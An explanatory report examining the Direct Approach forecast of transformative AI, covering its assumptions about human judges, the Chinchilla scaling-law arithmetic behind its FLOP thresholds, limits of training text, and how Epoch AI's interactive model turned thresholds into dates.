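Barnett acknowledges that research includes proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data, and that he treats all of this as part of writing the paper. He thinks this simplification "may not be entirely unrealistic". If a paper is good, and its authors didn't commit fraud or try many analyses until one looked significant, then the process that produced it presumably included every essential step of research.

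Readers questioned this in the comments on his post. One accepted that writing a good paper includes doing good research as a subtask, but objected that most science requires observing the world. Scientists spend so much on equipment because they have to check their ideas against reality, which they can't do by reading. The commenter allowed that a model might predict the results of some experiments from existing text. But they argued that a scaling law measured on text might not describe a system that was doing science, and that some of the "irreducible" loss might become reducible once a model could make observations.

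Barnett agreed that models able to reason reliably at a human level might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away, because science takes more than good reasoning. He also set aside the problem of hallucination.

A judge who only reads a paper could not tell well-invented measurements from real ones, as with the invented rainfall figure. A model could therefore pass as a scientist for many papers without running an experiment, so convincing papers would not show that it can do research. They are the most reliable evidence in mathematics and parts of computer science, where a reader can check most of the work from the page. AI-written papers from 2025 and 2026 have since provided real cases to examine.

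### New results and remembered ones

The objection that important papers go beyond all earlier ones also applies to the choice of science. Barnett replied that language models seem to do more than imitate their training text, and learn the skills that let them write as well as people. If so, those skills might carry over to unsolved problems. But the formula has no term for how well skills transfer to new problems, because it measures only how closely a model matches existing text.

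Researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen, so memorising old papers is not enough to lower it. However, that text usually comes from the same period as the training data, which may include other papers on the same findings. A model writing the next important paper would have no such papers to draw on, so the loss probably understates how hard new research is. This matters less for ordinary science, where many papers apply known methods to new cases. A model that could do a large amount of this work cheaply might still speed up science a great deal.

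Another commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* cited AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's distinction between knowing how to do many things and being able to figure out how to do something new. The commenter thought that perplexity, and therefore loss, mixes the two. Recalling a known proof and finding a new one both make the next token easier to predict. The commenter proposed testing whether a model given only the information Isaac Newton had before he formulated his laws of motion would arrive at equivalent laws. That test is hard to run because today's large models were trained on text about Newton's laws, and too little text survives from before Newton to train a large model on that alone.

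A more sympathetic reader reported that losses calculated from the Chinchilla scaling law correlate well with scores on the MMLU exam questions. This supports using loss as a measure of ability in general, but it does not answer the objection about research, because exam questions have known answers and a model may have learnt many of them. In his own list of the method's weaknesses, Barnett calls its interpretation of loss "somewhat dubious" and says forecasters may need results on practical benchmarks instead.

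### Short results that take long thought

One reader doubted that the length of the finished paper was the right length to use, because equations that describe reality tend to be short, but finding one may require keeping many things in mind at once. The reader was unsure whether this argument wrongly assumed that machines work the way humans do. Barnett's post partly answers this doubt by noting that forecasters can represent their uncertainty about the length with a distribution. Epoch did so, and the upper part of its distribution covers texts far longer than a paper.

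However, requiring a longer text is not obviously the right remedy. Suppose a model writes a plausible paper but gets the central equation wrong. If the judge can check the equation, the paper fails even if the equation is only a few tokens long. The difficulty of finding the equation raises the model's loss on those tokens, and requiring a longer text does not directly address that difficulty.

Scientists work from notes, failed attempts and drafts that never appear in print. A model that writes the finished paper from beginning to end without these has to do the equivalent work while it generates each token. This is harder than what scientists do, so a model that can write out its reasoning first may need less training compute. That fits the description of the result as a soft upper bound.

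The speed of models makes the standard even stricter than it needs to be, since a far slower system could still transform science. A commenter estimated that people take six or seven orders of magnitude longer than a model to produce a paper, so a model that could really write new ones would be "ridiculously overpowered". At 50 tokens per second, for example, a model would finish the average paper in under two minutes.

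### A few tokens that decide the result

The loss weights every token equally, but a few tokens can determine whether a paper is right. Suppose a 5,600-token paper contains a ten-step calculation, with each step one token long and fully determined by the text before it. The model gives the correct token a probability of one half at each step and matches human writing perfectly everywhere else. It then gets all ten steps right in about one paper in a thousand. Each step adds 0.69 nats of reducible loss, or 6.9 nats in total. Averaged over the whole paper, that is only 0.0012 nats per token, about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

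By the formula, an ideal judge would need about 1,400 tokens to identify this model, so it would usually succeed within the first paper. A human judge with a slowdown factor of 50, close to the median of the Epoch staff's guesses, would need about 71,000 tokens, or nearly 13 papers. Under this method, the model would therefore be well above the median requirement of 21,000 tokens, even though almost all of its papers contain a mistake.

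Using one slowdown factor for all evidence is a problem because it treats every flaw as equally easy to overlook. An expert reviewer would concentrate on the calculation and might find the mistake in the first paper. This problem is more serious than Sempere's worry that a model would occasionally show obvious signs of being a machine, because a model can meet the requirement without being competent, and the compute estimate is then no longer an upper bound.

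Equal weighting can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model uses commas or common phrases in slightly unusual proportions, its loss rises and a judge can identify it sooner, even if its science is sound. This kind of error only makes the upper bound looser. To find out which kind dominates, researchers would have to compare the loss with the quality of the science. Barnett and Besiroglu recommend related research on how loss corresponds to benchmark results.

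### Internet text and scientific text

Averaging over different kinds of text raises a similar problem. The Chinchilla scaling law describes loss on general text, but the reference task concerns scientific papers. A commenter on Barnett's post saw no reason why the loss should be the same on both, and expected the scaling laws to differ too. Another suspected that developers had already trained on all the scientific papers they could obtain. If future models get most of their extra data from elsewhere, their overall loss may keep falling while their scientific ability does not improve.

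This could distort the method's estimate. Suppose that scientific papers make up 5 percent of the text used to measure the loss, and that a model starts with a reducible loss of 0.24 nats per token on every kind of text. More training then halves the reducible loss on the other 95 percent but leaves it unchanged on papers. The overall reducible loss falls to about 0.13. By the formula, an ideal judge now needs about 14 tokens instead of 7, even though a judge who reads only scientific papers still needs 7.

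Barnett agreed that other kinds of training data might have substantially different scaling laws. He had no scaling data on better text than DeepMind had used, and said he would love to know how performance on scientific tasks scales. He cared more about explaining the method than about any conclusion, and at first left his forecast out of the post. The February report warns that the scaling law applies only to the model and dataset in the original experiments. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) supports this warning, since it also describes scaling laws as specific to the training distribution. Epoch AI says its guesses for the method's parameters account for the difference between internet and scientific data, but it makes no separate adjustment for it. Scientific text could be easier or harder to learn than internet text, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

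### From good reasoning to a changed economy

The final inference, that automated research would make AI transformative, concerns economics more than language models. The February report assumes that training a language model to stay coherent over long enough texts makes transformative AI possible. Barnett conceded in the comments that his post rested on a similar assumption, that transformative AI will follow high-quality AI thinkers. He had not defended this assumption because he considered it separate from the report's purpose, and he also found it questionable.

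Barnett proposed to study what happens after such machines arrive by combining the Direct Approach with Tom Davidson's broader model of AI takeoff, which explicitly represents the economic processes behind AI progress, but he had not yet done so. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that existing models were probably worse. Sempere recommended publication, writing that even readers who thought the method insufficient on its own could use its result as an input to other forecasts. The result is easier to defend as an estimate of the compute needed for reliable reasoning over long texts, which is what Barnett said he was trying to measure, than of the compute needed to transform the economy.

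## From the required length of text to a number of FLOP

The required length and the slowdown factor determine how small a model's reducible loss must be. Barnett and Besiroglu then use the Chinchilla scaling law to find the training run that reaches this loss with the fewest FLOP. They present most of their results as charts and print few numbers. Unless a sentence credits someone else, the numbers below were calculated for this report from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

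### The cheapest run for a given loss

With a fixed budget of $C = 6ND$ FLOP, a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to train it on about 1 percent less text. At the best split, this trade no longer helps, because the loss saved by the extra parameters equals the loss added by the missing tokens:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Solving this together with $ND = C/6$ gives the compute-optimal sizes:

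$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \approx 1.34$$

Putting these sizes back into the reducible loss, $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, leaves a formula with only the budget in it:

$$L - E \approx \frac{1{,}071}{C^{0.1535}}$$

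The exponent is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 0.0952/0.62. Liu gets the same formula with slightly rounder numbers, 1,070 and 0.154. For Chinchilla's budget of $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the formula gives 0.24 nats per token. Chinchilla's actual size and training data give 0.25, because under this fit a smaller model trained on more text would do better.

An ideal judge needs 1.76 divided by the reducible loss to reach 90 percent confidence, and a human judge needs $s$ times as many tokens. The k-performance of a compute-optimal model is therefore

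$$K \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E} \approx 0.00164 \, s \, C^{0.1535}$$

Under this formula, doubling the length takes about 91 times the compute, which Liu rounds to 100 as a rule of thumb. Ten times the length takes about 3.3 million times the compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart of the formula, which they describe as showing a linear relationship between compute and k-performance, has a straight line only because both axes are logarithmic. On ordinary axes, the line would flatten quickly.

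Solving for the budget gives the FLOP threshold:

$$C \approx \left(610 \times \frac{K}{s}\right)^{6.51}$$

The required length and the slowdown factor affect the threshold only through their ratio, $K/s$, which is the number of tokens after which an ideal judge would identify the model. The threshold grows as this ratio raised to a power of about six and a half, so doubling the required length or halving the slowdown factor raises it by almost two orders of magnitude.

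### A paper-length example

Suppose the model's text has to pass as human-written for 5,600 tokens, the length of an average scientific paper, and the human judge is 50 times slower than an ideal one. An ideal judge would then need 5,600/50 = 112 tokens to tell the difference, so the reducible loss must be 1.76/112, or 0.0157 nats per token, about a sixteenth of Chinchilla's. Dividing 1,071 by 0.0157 gives roughly 68,000, and raising this to the power 6.51 gives $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, or $10^{31.5}$.

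That is about 50 million times the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The compute-optimal model would have about $10^{14}$ parameters, 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla, and would train on $5 \times 10^{16}$ tokens, 37,000 times as many.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges. Its last row uses the medians of the Epoch staff's guesses for both inputs.

| Required length (tokens) | Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Reducible loss (nats per token) | FLOP threshold | Training tokens |
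|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 1 | 5,600 | 0.00031 | $10^{42.5}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 5,600 | 10 | 560 | 0.0031 | $10^{36.0}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 5,600 | 50 | 112 | 0.0157 | $10^{31.5}$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 5,600 | 250 | 22 | 0.078 | $10^{26.9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 21,000 | 53 | 396 | 0.0044 | $10^{35.1}$ | $5 \times 10^{18}$ |

The slowdown factors of 10 and 250 are close to the 15th and 85th percentiles of the staff's guesses, and the resulting thresholds differ by nine orders of magnitude. The longer text in the last row raises the threshold by about 3.6 orders of magnitude over the paper-length example.

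Liu's cost estimate depends heavily on what he assumes about the judge. He assumes that GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and that the slowdown factor is 10, and calculates that GPT-4 would survive for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, so a model that survived for a whole paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost 10 million dollars to train, the paper-writing model would cost $2 \times 10^{16}$ dollars, or 200 years of world economic output. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. But if the slowdown factor is 50 and the rest of his calculation is unchanged, the cost falls to less than 600 billion dollars, or about two days of world output. Both slowdown factors are well within the range that Epoch's staff considered plausible.

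The judge's confidence level also matters, though less. A judge who must be 99 percent sure reads about 2.6 times as much text as one who stops at 90 percent, so a model with a higher loss can go undetected for the length of a paper. With a slowdown factor of 50, requiring 99 percent confidence instead of 90 lowers the threshold from $10^{31.5}$ to $10^{28.8}$ FLOP. The method gives no reason to prefer 90 percent, but a forecaster who measured the slowdown factor at one confidence level could at least use that level throughout.

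### How much the scaling law's constants matter

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the web version of the forecast, gives the constant $A$ as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. The web page's other constants match theirs after rounding, so 306 looks like a misprint for 406. Epoch's stated uncertainty would not explain the difference, because the page gives $A$ a standard deviation of 25, which puts 406 four standard deviations away. If the calculation used 306, the effect was small. The threshold in the paper-length example would fall from $3 \times 10^{31}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, or about a third of an order of magnitude.

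The exponents matter much more, because the formula for the threshold raises a large number to a power that depends on them. Hoffmann and colleagues print $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to two decimal places. If both true values were 0.005 higher, or both 0.005 lower, the threshold would move by about half an order of magnitude with the other constants unchanged. Epoch AI assigns each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, ten times that difference. Lowering both by 0.05 raises the threshold in the example from $10^{31.5}$ to $10^{37.5}$, and raising both by 0.05 lowers it to $10^{27.2}$. Both exponents are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but lowering only one still raises the threshold by two to four orders of magnitude.

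These calculations also assume that the formula still holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at fixed budgets, the largest budget was $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Their biggest test of the result, Chinchilla, used about 200 times more. The paper-length example requires nearly eight orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that their bound requires the scaling law to hold over many more orders of magnitude, but the curve in their chart uses the published constants with no allowance for error.

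### The range that Barnett and Besiroglu reported

Barnett and Besiroglu plot the relationship between compute and k-performance for slowdown factors of 2, 10, 50 and 250, with Chinchilla marked for comparison. They then sample both inputs from the distributions that Epoch's staff guessed, and plot the resulting distribution over the maximum FLOP needed for transformative AI. They describe these results as "highly preliminary" and mainly an illustration.

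The distribution spans much of that plot's axis, which runs from $10^5$ to $10^{65}$ FLOP. The staff's guesses imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude for the slowdown factor and 0.8 for the required length. If the two are independent, their ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.07 orders of magnitude. The scaling law multiplies this by 6.5, so the FLOP threshold has a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. The median is about $10^{35}$ FLOP, and the middle 80 percent of the distribution runs from about $10^{26}$ to $10^{44}$.

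That interval covers 18 orders of magnitude, even without counting uncertainty about the scaling law. It is not much narrower than Cotra's distribution, which Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised for spanning more than 20. Their stronger claim is that experiments could narrow the range by several orders of magnitude, whereas an experiment on language models cannot settle how much computation evolution used. The arithmetic supports this, since measuring the slowdown factor exactly would shrink the 80 percent interval to about 13 orders of magnitude. The interval would still be very wide because no comparable measurement fixes the required length.

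About 7 percent of the distribution lies below $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run at the time. Taken literally, this means a 7 percent chance that someone had already trained transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the distribution to account for the fact that nobody had.

### Barnett's own estimate

Barnett, who did not rely on the staff's guesses for his own view, suggested choosing the slowdown factor by estimating the length of text over which Chinchilla could reason coherently about 90 percent of the time. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a factor of at least 10 but below 50. Those factors correspond to the lengths worked out earlier for Chinchilla, about 73 tokens (roughly a tweet) and 370 tokens (roughly a few paragraphs).

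The forecaster then follows the line for that factor up to the length of a scientific paper. Factors between 10 and 50 give thresholds between $10^{36}$ and $10^{31.5}$ FLOP for a 5,600-token paper. Barnett said this kind of reasoning had convinced him that about $10^{40}$ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound for training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate was between $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$ FLOP. Later in 2023 he centred his own distribution on about $10^{32}$ FLOP with that year's algorithms. Its standard deviation was about three orders of magnitude, less than half the spread that the staff's guesses imply.

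Choosing the factor this way makes the method simpler than it looks. Once a forecaster has decided that Chinchilla can manage $k_0$ tokens, the threshold for a text of length $K$ is

$$C \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \times \left(\frac{K}{k_0}\right)^{6.51}$$

The calculation no longer uses the entropy of text, the judge's confidence level or the constant 1,071. It uses only one opinion about an existing model, Chinchilla, and one exponent from the scaling law. It therefore avoids several objections to the derivation, including the dispute about what $E$ measures, as long as the reducible loss keeps falling along the same curve. But it also gives up most of what the derivation was supposed to provide, because the opinion about Chinchilla replaces the theory of the ideal judge.

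It is hard to choose a slowdown factor from a forecaster's opinion of how long a model's text stays coherent. A passage can be coherent and still recognisable as a machine's, for instance because it is blander than what people write. A judge who looks only for incoherence would therefore read further than one who uses every clue, so a factor based on coherence will be too high for a good judge. The method also requires the factor to be the same for a tweet and a paper, which nobody had tested. Small differences of opinion change the threshold a great deal. A forecaster who thinks Chinchilla is coherent for 100 tokens gets a threshold of about $10^{35.2}$ FLOP for a paper, while one who thinks it is coherent for 200 gets about $10^{33.2}$.

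### A safe premise and a usable number

The assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is safest with an ideal judge, which misses no common defect. But with an ideal judge, the threshold for a single paper is $10^{42.5}$ FLOP, which is above Barnett's hard upper bound of $10^{40}$ FLOP. For a 5,600-token paper, that bound corresponds to a judge about 2.5 times slower than ideal, and his central range corresponds to a judge between about 14 and 85 times slower.

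The lower thresholds come from accepting a worse model. With a slowdown factor of 50, an ideal judge would need only 112 tokens, a few sentences, to identify the text of a model that just meets the requirement. Over the whole paper, the evidence that a model wrote it adds up to about 88 nats. The ten-step calculation that a model gets right only once in a thousand papers adds 6.9 nats, so a paper could contain twelve such calculations, nearly all with errors, and the model would still meet the requirement. With a factor of 250, the paper could contain more than sixty.

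Taken further, the argument absurdly implies that Chinchilla itself could do science as well as scientists if the human judge were slow enough. Chinchilla would have a k-performance of 5,600 tokens for a judge about 780 times slower than ideal, and Epoch's distribution gives roughly a 5 percent chance that the human judge is at least that slow. If the judge turned out to be that poor, everyone would conclude instead that it was no use for measuring competence.

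People may need more text than an ideal judge mainly because they overlook harmless differences of style, in which case the lower thresholds would be justified. A scientist who ignored all of these differences but caught every error of reasoning would have a high slowdown factor and still be an excellent judge of competence. The slowdown factor measures how much evidence a judge misses but not what kind, so it cannot show whether people mainly miss differences of style.

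The choice of slowdown factor is harder to defend because the definition of k-performance allows the judge unlimited time and any tools. If a laboratory released a program that detects machine-written text and lowered an expert's slowdown factor from 50 to 10, the threshold for a paper would rise from $10^{31.5}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP, even though the model's science had not changed. Restricting the judge to scientific errors would solve this, but we could no longer calculate the score from the loss alone.

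Epoch AI thinks its soft upper bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep learning models that generate one token at a time remain the main approach. With a careless judge, however, the bound may be too low, because a model can reach the threshold and still be unable to do the work. The table's bottom rows for a 5,600-token paper are therefore much less reliable as upper bounds than its top rows.

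### More text than people have written

The paper-length example requires $5 \times 10^{16}$ training tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the world's stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, or $3 \times 10^{14}$, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough for training and already allows for developers reusing it several times. The example needs about 170 times the central estimate and about 50 times the top of the interval.

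Scientific writing is even scarcer. Epoch based its figure for average paper length on 120 million papers. At 5,600 tokens each, those papers would contain about 0.7 trillion tokens, less than half of what Chinchilla trained on.

The amount of text required depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The fitted formula gives a ratio of about 500 in the example. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 would reduce the requirement to about $10^{16}$ tokens, which is still more than 30 times the estimated stock of text.

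According to Villalobos and colleagues, the stock is large enough for a compute-optimal run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The fitted formula requires more text for the same compute, so it reaches the limit at about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Barnett's entire central range is above both figures. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

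A developer who has run out of text can still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining, and find that it can provide the equivalent of up to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The gains level off because, with $D$ fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the term $B/D^{\beta}$ stays at 0.036 nats however many parameters the model has. The paper-length example requires the parameter and data terms to total only 0.0157 nats. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would identify even an infinitely large model after about 2,400 tokens, less than half a paper. With 1,000 trillion tokens of training text, the judge would need about 3,400.

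If the formula is right and human text is the only training data, no amount of compute is enough to reach the threshold in the example. The upper bound of $10^{31.5}$ FLOP holds only if developers have as much suitable text as the compute-optimal run would use. But if a human judge is at least 116 times slower than ideal, a sufficiently large model trained on the 300 trillion tokens could pass as human for the length of one paper. Under the staff's distributions for both the judge and the required length, there is about a one in five chance that the existing stock of text would be enough.

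Villalobos and colleagues do not expect progress to stop when the text runs out. They point to model-generated data, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from each token, and they expect heavy investment to make some of these work. In 2024, generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. The Direct Approach also requires models to come closer to human writing, and training on machine-written text is not an obvious way to learn what people would have written. Generated data might well improve a model's reasoning without reducing its loss on human text. The model could then become transformative while the formula still placed it far below the threshold.

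These alternatives need not follow the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, so a count of actual FLOP along their curve has little meaning once human text is exhausted. The threshold makes more sense as effective FLOP, counted as if 2022 methods had enough text. A method that learns as much from one token as Chinchilla learned from a hundred would then count as algorithmic progress. The number remains usable in a forecast, but forecasters must predict how quickly developers will find substitutes for human text as well as how quickly computers will get cheaper.

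## From the FLOP threshold to a date, May 2023 to January 2024

To turn a FLOP threshold into a date, a forecaster must estimate when developers will be able to afford a training run that large. Epoch released an interactive model for this in May 2023. Like Cotra's Biological Anchors, it forecasts spending, hardware and algorithms separately, but it uses the Direct Approach to estimate the compute requirement instead of comparisons with the brain.

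### How the model simulates a date

As in Cotra's forecast, spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the largest run possible in a given year, which Epoch calls physical FLOP. The gain from better algorithms since 2023 converts this to effective FLOP. A simulated run of the model reaches transformative AI in the first year $t$ in which

$$I_t \times F_t \times A_t > T$$

where $I_t$ is spending on one training run, $F_t$ is FLOP per dollar, $A_t$ is the algorithmic gain and $T$ is the threshold. The program draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result year by year, and then repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 is the share of simulated runs that have passed the threshold by then.

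Epoch AI puts the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, based on a tentative guess about GPT-4. At $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, that buys $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. In the last version of the model, spending grows by 146 to 246 percent a year (an 80 percent interval), or by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5. Spending can't grow this fast forever, so each simulation limits the share of world output that a developer would spend on one training run. The median limit is about 0.14 percent, or $165 billion at 2023 output, with an 80 percent interval from 0.0137 to 1.46 percent. Growth in spending starts to slow before spending reaches the limit, and afterwards spending grows only as fast as the world economy.

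For hardware, the model uses an earlier projection of the speed of top graphics chips and adds gains from designing chips specifically for AI, up to a factor of 250. It assumes that a chip costs $5,000 and that developers replace chips sooner when speed improves faster. They replace a chip after three years if speed grows by 30 percent a year, and after twelve years if progress stops.

The algorithmic forecast starts from computer vision, where the compute needed for a given result had been falling by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5). Epoch's staff then guessed how progress towards transformative AI would compare. Their median guess, given in the model's appendix, was about two thirds of the vision rate, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 1.8). The model also caps the total gain, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude.

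### Updating on the absence of transformative AI

Epoch adjusts the threshold twice before using it. One adjustment handles the probability that the Direct Approach assigns to thresholds developers have already passed. Barnett and Besiroglu's February 2023 notebook did not yet include this adjustment. It gave about a 12 percent chance that transformative AI already existed, slightly more than the 11 percent chance it gave of arrival between then and 2027. (The 12 percent differs from the 7 percent implied by the percentiles printed in the report because the notebook's inputs changed often.) Barnett did not think 12 percent was that bad, because he had estimated the inputs without checking what they implied about the past.

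Cotra had handled the same problem by cutting off part of her distribution and rescaling the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu argue in an appendix that cutting everything below $10^{25}$ FLOP would make the probability jump from zero to its full value at that point. Someone who sees that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is nowhere near transformative should also become more doubtful that $10^{26}$ would be enough.

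They wanted a smoother update but knew of no principled way to do it. They settled on treating the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. In the simplest reading of their description, if the threshold is $T$ and the largest runs use $C$ FLOP, the expected number of arrivals per year is $(C/T)^{0.3}$. The chance of seeing no arrival over several periods, each lasting $y_i$ years with runs of $C_i$ FLOP, is then

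$$\exp\left(-\sum_i y_i \left(\frac{C_i}{T}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

Epoch AI enters eight years at $10^{17}$ FLOP, two at $10^{23}$ and one at $10^{25}$. The update multiplies the original weight of each possible threshold by this chance. A threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP keeps 0.2 percent of its weight, $10^{25}$ keeps 22 percent, $10^{27}$ keeps 68 percent and $10^{30}$ keeps 95 percent. The staff's distribution has a median of about $10^{35}$ FLOP. The update raises that median by about one order of magnitude and leaves less than 1 percent of the probability below $10^{25}$ FLOP.

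The exponent of 0.3 is a choice, and Epoch AI says it only sets how smooth the update is. A much larger exponent would approximate a sharp cutoff at $10^{25}$, while a smaller one would extend the doubt to higher thresholds. The choice mainly affects the probability that transformative AI arrives within the first few years, since the probabilities of thresholds above $10^{30}$ hardly change.

### The 5/7 adjustment

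The other adjustment, which Epoch added on 31 July 2023, lowers the threshold because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound and the model needs a central estimate. It shrinks the distribution towards $10^{25}$ FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on the logarithmic scale:

$$\log_{10} T_{\text{new}} = 25 + \frac{5}{7}\left(\log_{10} T - 25\right)$$

A threshold of $10^{35}$ is ten orders of magnitude above $10^{25}$. Five sevenths of ten is 7.1, so the new threshold is about $10^{32}$ FLOP, nearly a thousand times lower. The threshold for the paper-length example falls from $10^{31.5}$ to $10^{29.6}$ if the slowdown factor is 50, and from $10^{42.5}$ to $10^{37.5}$ if the judge is ideal.

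A method that needs less compute might exist, which justifies lowering the threshold but not by this particular amount, and the model's write-up does not derive 5/7. The reduction is three orders of magnitude at $10^{35}$, which fits Epoch AI's view that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but it is almost six at $10^{45}$.

Shrinking thresholds towards $10^{25}$ has a practical advantage over dividing them all by the same factor. If Epoch had divided every threshold by a thousand, those between $10^{25}$ and $10^{28}$ would have fallen below $10^{25}$, which would have undone much of the non-arrival update. But shrinking also changes how the threshold depends on the task. With this adjustment, doubling the required length of text multiplies the threshold by 25 instead of 91, as if language models improved faster with scale than Hoffmann and colleagues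 had measured, which the argument about methods that need less compute does not imply.

The adjustment may also count the same progress twice. A method that needs less compute belongs in the threshold if it already existed in 2023, but if researchers discover it later, the algorithmic part of the model should already include it. The adjustment also depends on the assumption that the bound can only be too high, although a judge who overlooks serious errors can make it too low.

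### How the forecast moved

The February notebook had put the median date at about 2041. Epoch then changed the interactive model's default inputs several times. In July 2023, along with the 5/7 adjustment, it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress (0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year) with a slower estimate based on computer vision (0.21 to 0.65). In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low thresholds in a few simulated runs.

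The largest change to the inputs came on 20 October 2023. Epoch raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91 percent a year to 146–246 percent, and its estimate of algorithmic progress to 0.24–0.78 orders of magnitude. The older spending estimate followed the trend for the very largest training runs. Epoch had come to think the trend for all significant runs was a better guide, even though the model forecasts the largest run.

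Until January 2024, the model's charts included only simulated runs that reached transformative AI by 2100. Epoch then added the other runs, which can only lower the probability shown for a given year. The last published output gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The median is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Convergence Analysis gives a median of 2033 and a 79 percent chance by 2100 in its May 2024 guide, so it probably used a different version of the model.

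Rebuilding the model from its appendix will not reproduce these results, because the appendix still lists the inputs from before July 2023. Those inputs are spending growth of 34 to 91 percent and algorithmic progress of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year.

Epoch AI offers the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation of trends would predict, not as its authors' considered view of when transformative AI will arrive. It adds that such models can overstate the chance of very late dates because they leave out the economic processes behind the trends. Tom Davidson's takeoff model includes those processes. A reader of Barnett's February post entered thresholds of $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$ FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044.

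### The same threshold with other forecasters' inputs

A comparison by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much the date depends on inputs other than the threshold. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Epoch's model, including the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Hadshar put the forecasts into the model and left the threshold unchanged.

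| | Epoch's inputs at the time | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Annual growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

The intervals are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's cover 80 percent and the forecasters' cover 90 percent. The post also shows the same median dates beside Epoch's older algorithmic input, so it is unclear which version of the model produced them. Hadshar found that growth in spending was the largest source of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

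The forecasters' own probabilities were far lower than the model's. When the institute asked them directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070 and the experts gave it 16 percent. With their views on spending and algorithms as inputs, the model produced 53 and 65 percent, so those views can't explain the gap. Either the forecasters thought transformative AI would need more compute than the model assumes, or they doubted that enough compute would bring it about.

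Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of transformative AI. The tournament counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous annual peak by more than 15 percent. In Epoch's model, transformative AI arrives as soon as the required effective FLOP are available. A forecaster could expect a model that writes excellent papers by 2050 and still consider growth above 15 percent very unlikely.

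### What the threshold contributes to the date

A simplified calculation separates the threshold from the other inputs. It starts with $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023. It assumes that algorithms improve at the model's median rate of 0.27 orders of magnitude a year and that FLOP per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for AI chips since 2023. It then applies the median limits on spending and algorithms and holds world output constant.

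| Threshold (FLOP) | Date if spending grows 63% a year | Date if spending grows 196% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{30}$ | 2030 | 2028 |
| $10^{32}$ | 2033 | 2030 |
| $10^{35}$ | 2038 | 2037 |
| $10^{40}$ | 2057 | 2057 |

The two growth rates are the midpoints of Epoch's estimates before and after October 2023. For a threshold of $10^{32}$ FLOP, the faster rate brings the date forward by three years. For $10^{35}$ or more, it makes little or no difference, because spending reaches its limit before the training run is large enough. At the faster rate, spending reaches that limit around 2030, and the date then depends on hardware and algorithms. This is why the model's probability rises quickly before 2030 and slowly afterwards.

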